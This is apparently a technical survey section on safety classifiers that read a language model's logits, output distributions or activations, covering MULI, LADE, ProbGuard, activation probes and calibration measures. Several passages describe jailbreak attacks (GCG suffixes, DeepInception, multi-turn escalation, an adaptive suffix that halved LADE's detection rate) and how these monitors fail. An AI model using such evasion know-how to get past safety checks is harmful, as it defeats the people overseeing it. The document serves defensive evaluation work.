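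Attacks that change the opening words of a reply generally weaken signals based on refusal, because most of the evidence is in those words. Lee and colleagues tested a mild version by adding an instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here is", and LADE still flagged more than 99% of harmful requests. However, they tuned LADE's settings separately for each model. No harmless request in the test included the instruction either, so LADE may have responded to the instruction more than to the harm.

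An attacker who knew every part of LADE evaded it more often. Lee and colleagues optimized a suffix for 50 harmful prompts to both draw a harmful reply from Llama 3 and move the request away from the harmful examples. LADE's detection rate fell from 100% to 48%. The same kind of attack on WildGuard reduced its detection rate to 22%. Lee and colleagues suggest that LADE is harder to evade because the attacker must make the same distribution both produce a harmful reply and avoid detection, whereas a separate guard model can be targeted separately. This seems plausible, though the evidence comes from one attack and 50 prompts.

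MULI and LADE finish before the reply model has written anything. They classify the request based on how the model is likely to respond, so they cannot determine whether the finished reply is harmful. A model may start by agreeing to a request and then give only general advice. A coding agent may receive a harmless request and still propose a command that deletes the wrong files, and the first token of its answer may not indicate this.

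### Following the score through the reply

The same kind of signal is available at every later token. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, compute a score at each step and call the method Temporal Logit Observability. It relies on two fixed lists of English phrases. One has 21 entries typical of compliance, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1", and the other has 26 typical of refusal, such as "I can't", "Sorry" and "illegal". The software converts the phrases to tokens and takes the ten highest logits from each list. The score at step t is

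S(t) = mean of the ten compliance logits − mean of the ten refusal logits

If the compliance logits average 14.2 and the refusal logits average 12.7, the score is 1.5. A positive score means the distribution favors complying. The subtraction matters because the two averages rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98. In a comparison on part of the data, the average score over a reply predicted the outcome with an area under the curve of 0.787, while the refusal logits alone reached 0.622.

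Park and colleagues tested four reply models against three attacks, with 60 harmful requests for each model-attack pair. One attack leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, GCG adds an optimized string of tokens to the request, and DeepInception wraps it in nested fiction. Llama Guard 3 classified each of the 720 attacks as successful or failed. The area under the curve is the chance that a successful attack scores higher than a failed one. Every request was harmful, so the figures do not measure how well the score separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

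| Reply model | First step | Mean of first five tokens | Mean of whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.883 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.738 | 0.683 | 0.796 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.647 | 0.634 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.574 | 0.551 |

On Qwen the score is barely better than chance, even when it uses the whole reply. Park and colleagues attribute this to the fixed word lists, which fit some models better than others. LADE avoids part of the problem by choosing its tokens from data.

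Even the result on Llama is weaker than it looks. The 0.852 is an average over the three attacks. The figure was 0.70 for DeepInception, which succeeded 33 times, and 0.94 and 0.92 for the other two, which succeeded only five and three times. Those last two figures could easily change with a few more prompts. The success labels are also uncertain, since Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human label on 102 of 132 clear cases.

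Park and colleagues also used the score in a rule for stopping replies. If the score has not dropped below zero within the first five tokens, the software replaces the rest of the reply with a refusal. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.6% to 13.1%. All of the improvement was on GCG and DeepInception attacks, and the rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks on any of the four models.

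Park and colleagues report no false alarms on plain harmless requests. This is surprising because the rule stops replies that show no sign of refusal, and one would expect those to include ordinary helpful answers. Presumably the score often dips below zero in normal text for reasons unrelated to refusing. When they put harmless requests into the same wrapping as the attacks, the rule stopped 46.0% of the replies. Adding a condition on the score before the first token cut this to 12.6%, but it also cut the drop in successful attacks from 26.5 percentage points to 17.1.

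The method needs the logits of specific words, however improbable they are. Park and colleagues simulated a hosted model that returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, a limit they consider typical. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens appeared among those 20, and the score computed from the available logits had almost no relation to the real one.

### Forecasting how the reply will end

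*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a check to predict the outcome from the distribution instead of looking for refusal words. It starts from the fact that the same opening can lead to different replies. After "Certainly, here is an overview of", a model may go on to give dangerous instructions or a harmless summary. Labelling those six words "safe" or "unsafe" would be arbitrary, but the chance that the finished reply is unsafe is well defined.

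Let x be the prompt, S the state of the reply after k tokens, and R a complete reply that the model might produce from there. A judge J gives 1 if R is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The risk is then

C = P(J(R) = 1 | x, S) = E[J(R)]

where E is the average over all the ways the model might continue, weighted by their probabilities. The second equality holds because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1. It also gives a way to estimate the risk, since an average can be approximated by sampling.

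For each opening, Huang and colleagues had the reply model generate 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens and sent every result to a judge. If the judge marks 4 of the 16 as unsafe, the estimated risk is 0.25. ProbGuard learns to predict this estimate. The researchers sample continuations only to prepare training and test data, so ProbGuard makes its prediction without generating any.

An estimate from 16 samples is somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 when the true risk is 0.25. Huang and colleagues compared smaller samples with 128 continuations of the same openings. With 16 samples, the typical error was 0.07, and 3.6% of the openings got a different safe or unsafe label than they did with 128. With 32 samples, these figures fell to 0.05 and 2.8%.

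The input to ProbGuard has to work for reply models with different vocabularies. At each step, the software takes the 50 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It turns each token into text and splits that text with ProbGuard's own tokenizer. It then looks up the embeddings of the pieces, which are the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens, and averages them to get one vector e for each of the 50 tokens. The vector for the step is the weighted sum

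z = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₅₀e₅₀

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, then z is 0.8 times the vector for "Sure" plus 0.2 times the vector for "Sorry". A guard model that reads ordinary text would receive only the vector for the word the reply model picked. After ten steps, ProbGuard receives the prompt and ten z vectors. It is a language model, by default a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, and returns a predicted risk Ĉ between 0 and 1.

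Training minimizes the loss

L = −[C ln Ĉ + (1 − C) ln(1 − Ĉ)]

For a target of 0.25, the loss is 0.56 if ProbGuard predicts 0.25, 1.16 if it predicts 0.01 and 1.75 if it predicts 0.9. The loss is always lowest when Ĉ = C, so it penalizes overconfidence in either direction.

Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on openings of 5 to 15 tokens, using 3,000 harmful examples from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuardMix and S-Eval. They tested it on 1,000 other prompts from each dataset with three reply models, for nine settings in total. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and target. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two after sorting predictions into ten bins.

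The table shows averages across the nine settings for ProbGuard and seven of its 13 baselines, all after ten tokens. The last column shows the share of jailbreak attempts that still produced a harmful reply from Qwen3 8B when the check could stop the reply at that point.

| Check | What it reads | Brier score | ECE | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard 8B | Output distributions | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.75% |
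| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Text, as it appears | 0.142 | 0.131 | 9.4% |
| ShieldGemma | Complete text | 0.148 | 0.134 | 7.6% |
| SCM | Text, as it appears | 0.156 | 0.136 | 4.7% |
| ShieldHead | Activations | 0.171 | 0.273 | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Complete text | 0.193 | 0.192 | 3.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Complete text | 0.311 | 0.318 | 2.42% |
| Linear activation probe | Activations | 0.519 | 0.597 | – |

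The other six baselines have average Brier scores between 0.18 and 0.58 and calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.61. ProbGuard has the lowest Brier score in all nine settings. According to the paper's abstract, it also has the best calibration in all nine, but ShieldHead has a slightly lower calibration error on S-Eval with Llama 3 (0.094 against 0.099).

ProbGuard's predictions improve a little as the reply grows. Between 5 and 20 tokens, its Brier score falls from 0.017 to 0.016 and its calibration error from 0.023 to 0.014. Unlike MULI, it needs a second model, which takes about 36 seconds to process 1,000 openings. A version with 0.6 billion parameters takes 13 seconds and 3.3 GB of memory, but lets 2.83% of attacks succeed, slightly more than Llama Guard 3. All versions need the 50 most probable tokens at each step, more than the 20 that Park and colleagues consider typical of a hosted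 model.

### What ProbGuard's figures measure

ProbGuard's training targets come from another classifier's verdicts. Huang and colleagues trained that classifier, CalibEval, because sending every continuation to a commercial model would have been slow and expensive. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CalibEval agrees with the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time and marks 5.8% of the safe replies as unsafe. If that false-positive rate holds for the sampled continuations, an opening that leads only to safe replies gets an average target of about 0.06 instead of 0, and ProbGuard learns to reproduce the error.

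The judges also differ in which replies they label unsafe. GPT-5 matches the same labels only 79.1% of the time and flags 41.4% of the replies labeled safe in the dataset. Huang and colleagues treat this as a weakness of GPT-5, but it could equally mean that GPT-5 applies a stricter standard. A ProbGuard score of 0.2 therefore means a 20% chance that CalibEval would flag the finished reply, and the same opening could have a quite different risk under another policy.

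The baselines are at a large disadvantage when measured against that target. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, yet Llama Guard 3 averages 0.31 and the linear probe 0.52. Classifiers that do worse than a constant are probably measuring something else. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and several others were built to judge complete text, and ten tokens of a reply may contain nothing to judge. A guard model that gives a high score because the prompt is harmful will look badly calibrated whenever the reply model goes on to refuse. Among the baselines, only Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM were designed for unfinished replies, and they rank first and third on Brier score.

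ProbGuard, by contrast, was trained on targets made by the same judge, with prompts from the same three datasets. A fairer baseline would be a text-only guard model trained on these targets. Huang and colleagues trained one to compare input representations, and its Brier score on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3 was 0.016, against 0.014 for ProbGuard. In that setting, nearly all of ProbGuard's advantage over the published guard models comes from the training target, and the output distribution adds little.

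The noise in the target makes ProbGuard look slightly worse than it is. An error of 0.07 in the sampled risk adds about 0.005 to any forecaster's Brier score, which could account for about a third of ProbGuard's score of 0.014.

The attack test applied six kinds of jailbreak to 200 harmful requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, for 1,200 attempts in total. Without a check, 45.8% succeeded, compared with 0.75% (9 attempts) with ProbGuard and 2.42% (29 attempts) with Llama Guard 3. Of the 20 extra successes against Llama Guard 3, 8 came from a single attack on the AdvBench requests. GPT-5 judged these replies, so the outcome does not depend on CalibEval. But Qwen3 8B was the only reply model in this test.

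All 1,200 attempts were harmful, so the success rates mean little without matching false-alarm rates. Huang and colleagues chose each check's threshold by maximizing F1 on held-out PKU-SafeRLHF data, which does not give the checks equal false-alarm rates. They do not report a false-alarm rate for ProbGuard at its chosen threshold. Llama Guard 3 has the lowest attack success of all the baselines but one of the poorer Brier scores, as one would expect from a check that flags too much.

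ProbGuard may have the same fault. Its training examples all came from harmful prompts, so its training data included unsafe replies and refusals but few ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Running it on XSTest at the same threshold would show how many harmless replies it cuts off. Comparing all the checks at the same false-alarm rate would show whether the gap between 9 and 29 successes remains.

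## What logits hold compared with internal activations

MULI and ProbGuard use the model's output, while an activation probe uses vectors that the model computes earlier. The logits are the last of those vectors multiplied by a single matrix, so simple algebra shows what information the logits keep and lose.

### From the hidden state to the logits

After its last layer and a final rescaling step, a language model has a vector h of d numbers for the current position, called the final hidden state. The output matrix W has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by h gives that token's logit, so

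logits = W h

For a linear classifier on the logits with the list of weights a,

a · (W h) = (Wᵀa) · h

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on h with weights Wᵀa. Every linear classifier on the logits is therefore also a linear classifier on the final hidden state.

The reverse holds if W has full column rank, which means that any change in h changes at least one logit. In that case the logits determine the state:

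h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ · logits

Llama 3.2 3B multiplies a final state of 3,072 numbers by a trained matrix to produce about 128,000 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The matrix has about forty times as many rows as columns, so it almost certainly has full column rank. If it does, the full set of logits contains the same information as the final state.

The difference between two label tokens keeps much less. It equals the row for "unsafe" minus the row for "safe", multiplied by h, so it measures the state along a single direction. Here is an example with a state of two numbers:

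| Token | Row of W | Logit if h = (1, 1) | Logit if h = (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| "safe" | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| "The" | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The logit difference is 1 for both states, so both have a label-token score of 0.731. The score depends only on the second number in h. A classifier with access to all three logits could also use the first number, which here equals the logit of "safe". For a fine-tuned guard model, losing this information may matter little, because training has aligned the verdict with the one direction that the score measures.

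### Probabilities and short lists of tokens

The log of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, as *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) sets out:

log p(token) = logit − log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

Log probabilities keep every difference between logits and lose only a constant added to all of them. The loss removes information about at most one direction of h, and only if moving along that direction raises all the logits by the same amount.

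When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on logits, its AUPRC on ToxicChat was 0.910, compared with 0.913 for log probabilities and 0.365 for raw probabilities. Raw probabilities hold the same information as log probabilities, but most of them are so close to zero that a linear classifier would need enormous weights to use them, and MULI's training penalizes large weights.

A list of the 20 most probable tokens holds far less information than the full logits. It gives at most 20 equations for the 3,072 unknowns in Llama's hidden state, and the tokens on the list change from one prompt to the next. Label-token scores are usually still available, because a model prompted with "Answer safe or unsafe" tends to rank both words near the top.

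Exact algebra also doesn't account for rounding. Hu and colleagues tested MULI on a quantized Llama 2 7B, which stores its weights with fewer bits. AUPRC fell from 0.914 to 0.784, and recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 43.9% to 18.2%. MULI relies on small differences between improbable tokens, which rounding errors may obscure. But quantization alters every layer, so the damage may also occur before the logits are computed.

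### What earlier layers can add

The model computes the final hidden state from the states in earlier layers, at the current position and all previous ones. Together, those earlier states hold at least as much information about the text as the final state does.

The final state may also lose information because a standard transformer uses it only to predict the next token. When the model generates later tokens, attention uses vectors from earlier layers, never the final state. Training therefore doesn't reward keeping a fact in the final state if it doesn't affect the next token. For example, a model might start its answer with "Here" whether the request is for a bread recipe or a phishing email. The final states just before that word could be quite similar, even if the middle layers clearly separate the topics.

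For each token, Llama 3.2 3B produces 29 vectors of 3,072 numbers, one from the embedding and one from each of its 28 layers. An activation probe can combine vectors from many token positions, whereas MULI uses only the logits at the position just before the reply begins.

### Accuracy on the same prompts

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Its probes combine the token vectors within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers and apply a linear classifier. The simplest probe takes a fixed average or maximum, another learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the largest uses self-attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information across tokens.

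The table shows results on ToxicChat prompts, and the probes use Llama 3.2 3B as the reply model. In the last two columns, the probes were trained on WildGuardMix instead of ToxicChat, and the guard models were also trained on data other than ToxicChat.

| Check | Added parameters | Extra model call | F1, trained on ToxicChat | AUPRC | F1, trained on other data | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
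| MULI (logits) | 0.13 million | No | 77.8% | 0.829 | – | – |
| Probe, fixed pooling | 0.003 million | No | 73.5% | 0.812 | 53.3% | 0.565 |
| Probe, learned weights | 0.10 million | No | 80.5% | 0.854 | 64.8% | 0.706 |
| Probe, self-attention | 35 million | No | 84.5% | 0.898 | 72.9% | 0.798 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 780 million | Yes | 82.2% | 0.885 | – | – |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | Yes | – | – | 70.8% | – |
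| Llama Guard | 7 billion | Yes | – | – | 61.6% | 0.626 |

The self-attention probe beats MULI by 6.7 points of F1, and on WildGuardMix it leads by 88.6% to 83.8%. The pooling probe does worse than MULI on both datasets even though it uses every layer, so access to activations is evidently not enough without a good way to select from them.

Meyoyan and Del Corro credit their MULI figure on ToxicChat to the 2023 article that introduced the dataset, but that article predates MULI. MULI's 0.13 million weights match the vocabulary size of Llama 3.2 3B, so Meyoyan and Del Corro probably ran MULI on that model themselves. Hu and colleagues reported an AUPRC of 0.913 with Llama 2 7B and 0.862 with Llama 3 8B, and found that MULI works better on models that are more resistant to jailbreaks. The 0.913 is higher than the self-attention probe's 0.898, but the test sets differ because Meyoyan and Del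 Corro kept only the prompts with human labels.

The comparison also changes several things at once, since the self-attention probe uses more positions and layers than MULI, has about 270 times as many weights, and is not linear. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 settings per dataset for their probes and describe no such search for MULI. A useful control would be a linear probe on the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt, which should do about as well as MULI by the algebra above. Adding positions, layers and nonlinearity to it one at a time would show which of them helps.

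Two results in their study suggest that the layers matter. On toxic prompts, the probe with learned weights spreads its weight over layers 17 to 28 instead of relying on the last one. The gap between logits and activations is also much larger on a task unrelated to refusing, sorting short texts by emotion, where MULI was right 64.1% of the time and the self-attention probe 87.7%. Safety training tends to make a model's next word depend on whether a prompt is toxic, but does little to make it depend on emotion.

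Every check in the table with results in both settings does much worse on unfamiliar data. MULI has no result in the last two columns, but Hu and colleagues ran a similar test. MULI had an AUPRC of 0.796 when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M and tested on ToxicChat, almost the same as the self-attention probe's 0.798. The reply models and training data differ, so this does not show that the two transfer equally well, but it makes the case for activations weaker than the in-distribution results suggest.

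The probes' speed advantage over separate guard models is clearer. Processing a prompt and writing one token took 26 milliseconds without a check, 31 with the learned-weights probe and 40 with the self-attention probe. Running WildGuard first brought the total to 100 milliseconds, and running Llama Guard 3 first brought it to 123.

### Tokens, hidden states and distributions as inputs

ProbGuard forecasts whether an unfinished reply will turn out unsafe. Huang and colleagues trained versions of it with different inputs on the same targets, using replies from Qwen3 8B. They then tested these versions on replies from three models to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Each cell shows the Brier score followed by the expected calibration error, and lower is better for both.

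| Input | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 0.016 / 0.018 | 0.029 / 0.041 | 0.006 / 0.006 |
| Hidden states | 0.089 / 0.029 | – | – |
| Output distributions | 0.014 / 0.025 | 0.023 / 0.028 | 0.004 / 0.007 |

Output distributions give the best Brier score on all three models, but sampled tokens give lower calibration error on Qwen and Gemma. The distribution helps most on Llama, a model absent from the check's training data.

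The poor Brier score for hidden states is more likely due to the classifier than to missing information. If the hidden states come from the last layer, they must contain the information in the distribution, because the model computes the distribution from them. Huang and colleagues call the hidden-state classifier a probe, which suggests that it is much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model that processes the distributions. The probe's calibration error is low despite its high Brier score, as one would expect if its forecasts are right on average but separate risky openings poorly from harmless ones.

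The empty cells are for Llama and Gemma, where Huang and colleagues mark the hidden-state probe as inapplicable. Another model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even when the length matches, the same position need not mean the same thing. Token probabilities are attached to words, so software can translate them from one model to another. A new reply model therefore requires a new activation probe but no change to ProbGuard.

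### Probes that score every token

A probe can produce a score at each token while the reply model is still writing. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small neural network to the final hidden state, the same vector that produces the logits. The training data label only whole prompts and replies, so every token in an unsafe reply, even "the", starts out labelled unsafe. During training, the method gradually shifts each token's label towards the class whose typical hidden states are most similar to that token's hidden state.

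With Gemma 2 9B, ShieldHead had an average F1 of 84.3% on two sets of replies, compared with 84.1% for WildGuard. ShieldHead takes 0.4 milliseconds per token, while a Llama model of similar size takes 48 milliseconds to generate one. ShieldHead's F1 depends on the reply model and averaged 79.7% with Llama 3.1 8B.

A five-layer network had an F1 about five points higher than a one-layer network on both prompts and replies. Both networks take the same vector as input, so the gain comes from the deeper classifier rather than from the language model's earlier layers. A similar network trained on the full set of logits might gain as much.

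Evidence for the individual token scores is thin. Xuan and colleagues had people label 2,694 tokens from 30 conversations, and ShieldHead's F1 on them was 84.7%. Since 1,745 of those tokens were labeled unsafe, flagging every token would have given an F1 of 78.6%.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini must combine many token scores into one decision. Kramár and colleagues built them to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged the scores missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. The probe they selected averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, and it missed 3%. They report that their best probes are about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, but that their methods do not significantly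 reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

Taking the highest score creates a different weakness, because a single alarming word can trigger the probe. A biologist's ordinary question about a pathogen may contain the same terms as a request for help with a weapon. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that requires more evidence. It averages the scores in windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest window scores. Training also penalizes isolated spikes in the probe's scores on harmless conversations.

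At a 1% false-positive rate, this increased recall by 35.55% over strong earlier probes, but the area under the curve rose only from 97.4% to about 98.2%. The probe still raises false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, and He and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

They also tested harmful requests written in ciphers. When the reply model could not decode the cipher, the probe was close to chance, with an area under the curve of about 60%. After they fine-tuned the reply model to decode it, the area rose to as much as 98.85% without retraining the probe. An activation probe can thus use what the reply model has learned, whereas a separate guard model would have to be trained to decode the cipher itself.

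### Who can get these numbers

Anyone who runs the model has both its logits and its activations, and the evidence above gives them little reason to use logits alone for a check. A customer of a hosted model can use only what the provider returns.

| Check | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Label-token score | Probabilities of two tokens, from any model that can act as judge |
| MULI | Logits or log probabilities of the whole vocabulary at the first reply token |
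| LADE | Probabilities of 500 chosen tokens at the first reply token |
| ProbGuard | The 50 most probable tokens at each step |
| Activation probe | The model's weights, or a provider willing to run the probe |

With a limit of 20 tokens, only the label-token score remains practical, and even that is becoming harder to obtain. Plaud (2026), in *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*, says that commercial providers increasingly hide output probabilities, but the abstract does not name the providers. It is therefore unclear which major providers still return them in late 2026, and for which models. Customers have to check the exact model, since support for token probabilities in one model does not guarantee support in another.

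Even where probabilities are available, a single run of a reasoning model can hide its uncertainty. The model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and by then the verdict is often nearly certain. Suppose a model reasons its way to "unsafe" in seven runs out of ten and gives that word a probability of 0.99, while in the other three runs it gives "unsafe" 0.02. The average is 0.70, but any single run shows either 0.99 or 0.02, so the operator would need several runs to see the model's uncertainty.

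Some interfaces let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites an OpenAI guide to this setting, accessed on August 21, 2026. If an interface returns the top 20 probabilities after applying the bias, a customer can use it to bring an improbable token into the top 20. A bias of 7 raises a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.1. The bias raises the token's log-odds by exactly 7, so subtracting 7 recovers the original log-odds. Covering Llama's whole vocabulary this way, 20 tokens at a time, would take about 6,400 queries per prompt.

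Even when the interface returns only text, a logit bias can be used to test whether a probability exceeds a chosen threshold t, and Plaud shows that one query is enough. For a label-token score, the operator can add the same large bias to "safe" and "unsafe" to rule out other words, subtract ln(t / (1 − t)) from the bias on "unsafe", and have the model write its most probable token. The model then writes "unsafe" only if the score is above t.

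When a command has a logit difference of 1.7, an operator can test a threshold of 0.9 by subtracting 2.2 from that difference, and the model outputs "safe". To test a threshold of 0.8, the operator subtracts 1.4, and the model outputs "unsafe". The score is therefore between 0.8 and 0.9 (it is 0.85). An operator who always blocks at 0.9 needs only the first query.

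## Whether the score matches the real frequency of violations

A score is calibrated when predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of violations. An operator who blocks every command scoring above 0.9 needs a calibrated score to conclude that at least nine in ten of the blocked commands break the policy.

Most studies of guard models measure the calibration of the model's confidence, which is the probability of the label it picks. A command with a score of 0.15 gets the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.85. With two labels, the confidence is never below 0.5.

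### Two measures of calibration

For verdicts, the expected calibration error (ECE) compares average confidence with accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 tool calls and three bins. Liu and colleagues use 15.

| Confidence | Calls | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of calls |
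|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.10. This guard is overconfident, because its average confidence is 85% but only 75% of its verdicts are correct. The formula takes absolute values, so an underconfident guard, with an average confidence of 75% and 85% of its verdicts correct, could have the same ECE.

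Small bins also inflate the measured calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated guard has ten verdicts in a bin at a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, since seven or nine of the ten may be correct instead of eight.

The Brier score, a mean squared difference, here compares each score with the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless item. Suppose a guard scores ten commands at 0.8 and six of them are violations. The Brier score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.28. That number splits into two parts:

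0.28 = (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24

The 0.04 comes from giving a score of 0.8 when the frequency of violations was 0.6. The 0.24 comes from giving all ten commands the same score, although six were violations and four were not. ECE measures only the first kind of error, which is why the hidden-state version of ProbGuard could have a low ECE but a poor Brier score.

### Ranking, decision boundary and stated probability

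A score has three separate properties, which are whether it ranks violations above harmless items, whether it falls on the right side of a fixed threshold, and whether it matches the true probability of a violation. The table shows four hypothetical checks on 50 violations and 50 harmless calls.

| Check | Scores of violations | Scores of harmless calls | Area under the curve | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 | Recall with no false alarms | ECE |
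|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | all 0.30 | all 0.10 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Constant | all 0.50 | all 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow | all 0.51 | all 0.49 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Saturated | 45 at 0.99, 5 at 0 | 45 at 0.01, 5 at 1 | 0.81 | 90% | 0% | 9% |

The shifted check scores every violation above every harmless case, but it catches no violations at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 removes all its errors. The constant check is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same score, so it can't separate violations from harmless cases. The narrow check makes no mistakes at 0.5, but its probabilities are far from the real frequency of violations. The saturated check has 90% accuracy and a fairly low ECE, but its five highest scores all belong to harmless cases, so any threshold low enough to catch a violation also flags those five.

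Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a guard's score of 0.8 is accurate on a test set where half the items are violations, so the odds that an item with that score is a violation are 4 to 1. If violations make up only 7% of real traffic, and the scores for violations and for harmless items are each distributed as before, the odds fall to 4 × 7/93, or about 0.30 to 1. An item scored 0.8 is then a violation 23% of the time. A low ECE on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in deployment.

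### What the base model contributes

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its training minimizes the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If "unsafe" follows a certain kind of question 70% of the time, the best prediction for that token is a probability of 0.7. This gives some reason to expect a base model to be calibrated about which word comes next in text like its training data, but it doesn't show that the model is calibrated about whether a command breaks an operator's policy.

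Later training can remove that incentive. Suppose a developer rewards the model with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, and 70% of the cases that look alike to the model are violations. If the model writes "unsafe" with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The reward is highest at q = 1, so this kind of training pushes the probability of "unsafe" towards certainty, even though that answer is wrong in three cases out of ten.

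The early evidence fits this account. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied whether models can judge their own answers. According to Liu and colleagues, it found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. In 2023, OpenAI reported that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had made GPT-4's calibration worse.

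*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026; not the Hu who led the MULI study) is a more recent content moderation benchmark with about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, half harmful and half harmless. The model chooses between (A), flag, and (B), do not flag, and the score is the label-token score for (A).

All six general-purpose models in the study were overconfident. The table shows five of them and a reasoning model made from Llama 3.1 8B. The last column measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from errors, with lower values being better. It is the average error rate among the most confident verdicts as that group grows from a few verdicts to all of them.

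| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 0.096 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 0.137 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 0.246 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 0.300 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 81.5% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 10.9% | 0.121 |

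An operator who chose among the first five models by ECE would pick OLMo, which misses more than half of the harmful items. The average ECE also doesn't show which verdicts to distrust. Llama 3.1 flags nearly everything with high confidence, so its ECE is 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on harmless ones.

All six models are instruction-tuned, and Hu did not test their base versions. The results show that tuned models are overconfident as moderators, but not how much of that overconfidence came from post-training.

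Hu also asked each model to state its confidence as a number from 1 to 10, and for every model this number had a lower ECE than the token probability. But Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that token probabilities work far better as a safety score when an operator can accept only 1% false positives. At that limit, stated confidence caught no violations on several datasets. A coarse scale gives many outputs the same top score, so a threshold must flag all of them or none, and even one false positive among them can rule out flagging the group. The two results are compatible because ECE measures calibration, while detection at a fixed false positive rate depends on how well the score ranks outputs.

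### Reasoning before the verdict

When a guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the probability of that verdict may mostly reflect how well it fits the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is correct.

Chegini and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the GuardReasoner dataset, which contains labelled conversations with written reasoning. They compared the model's verdicts with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts and replies. In both modes, they added the start of a fixed answer and read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe".

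With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of wrong verdicts. Without it, more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7. Reasoning improved accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5, where the guard caught 76.9% of violations and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items. But when Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, the guard caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without. On XSTest replies, the reasoning guard caught 97.4% of violations at the usual threshold and none at the strict one. Its wrong verdicts had scores as high as its correct ones, as with the saturated check above. Averaging the scores from the two modes kept most of the accuracy gained with reasoning at 0.5 and most of the higher detection rate without reasoning at the strict threshold.

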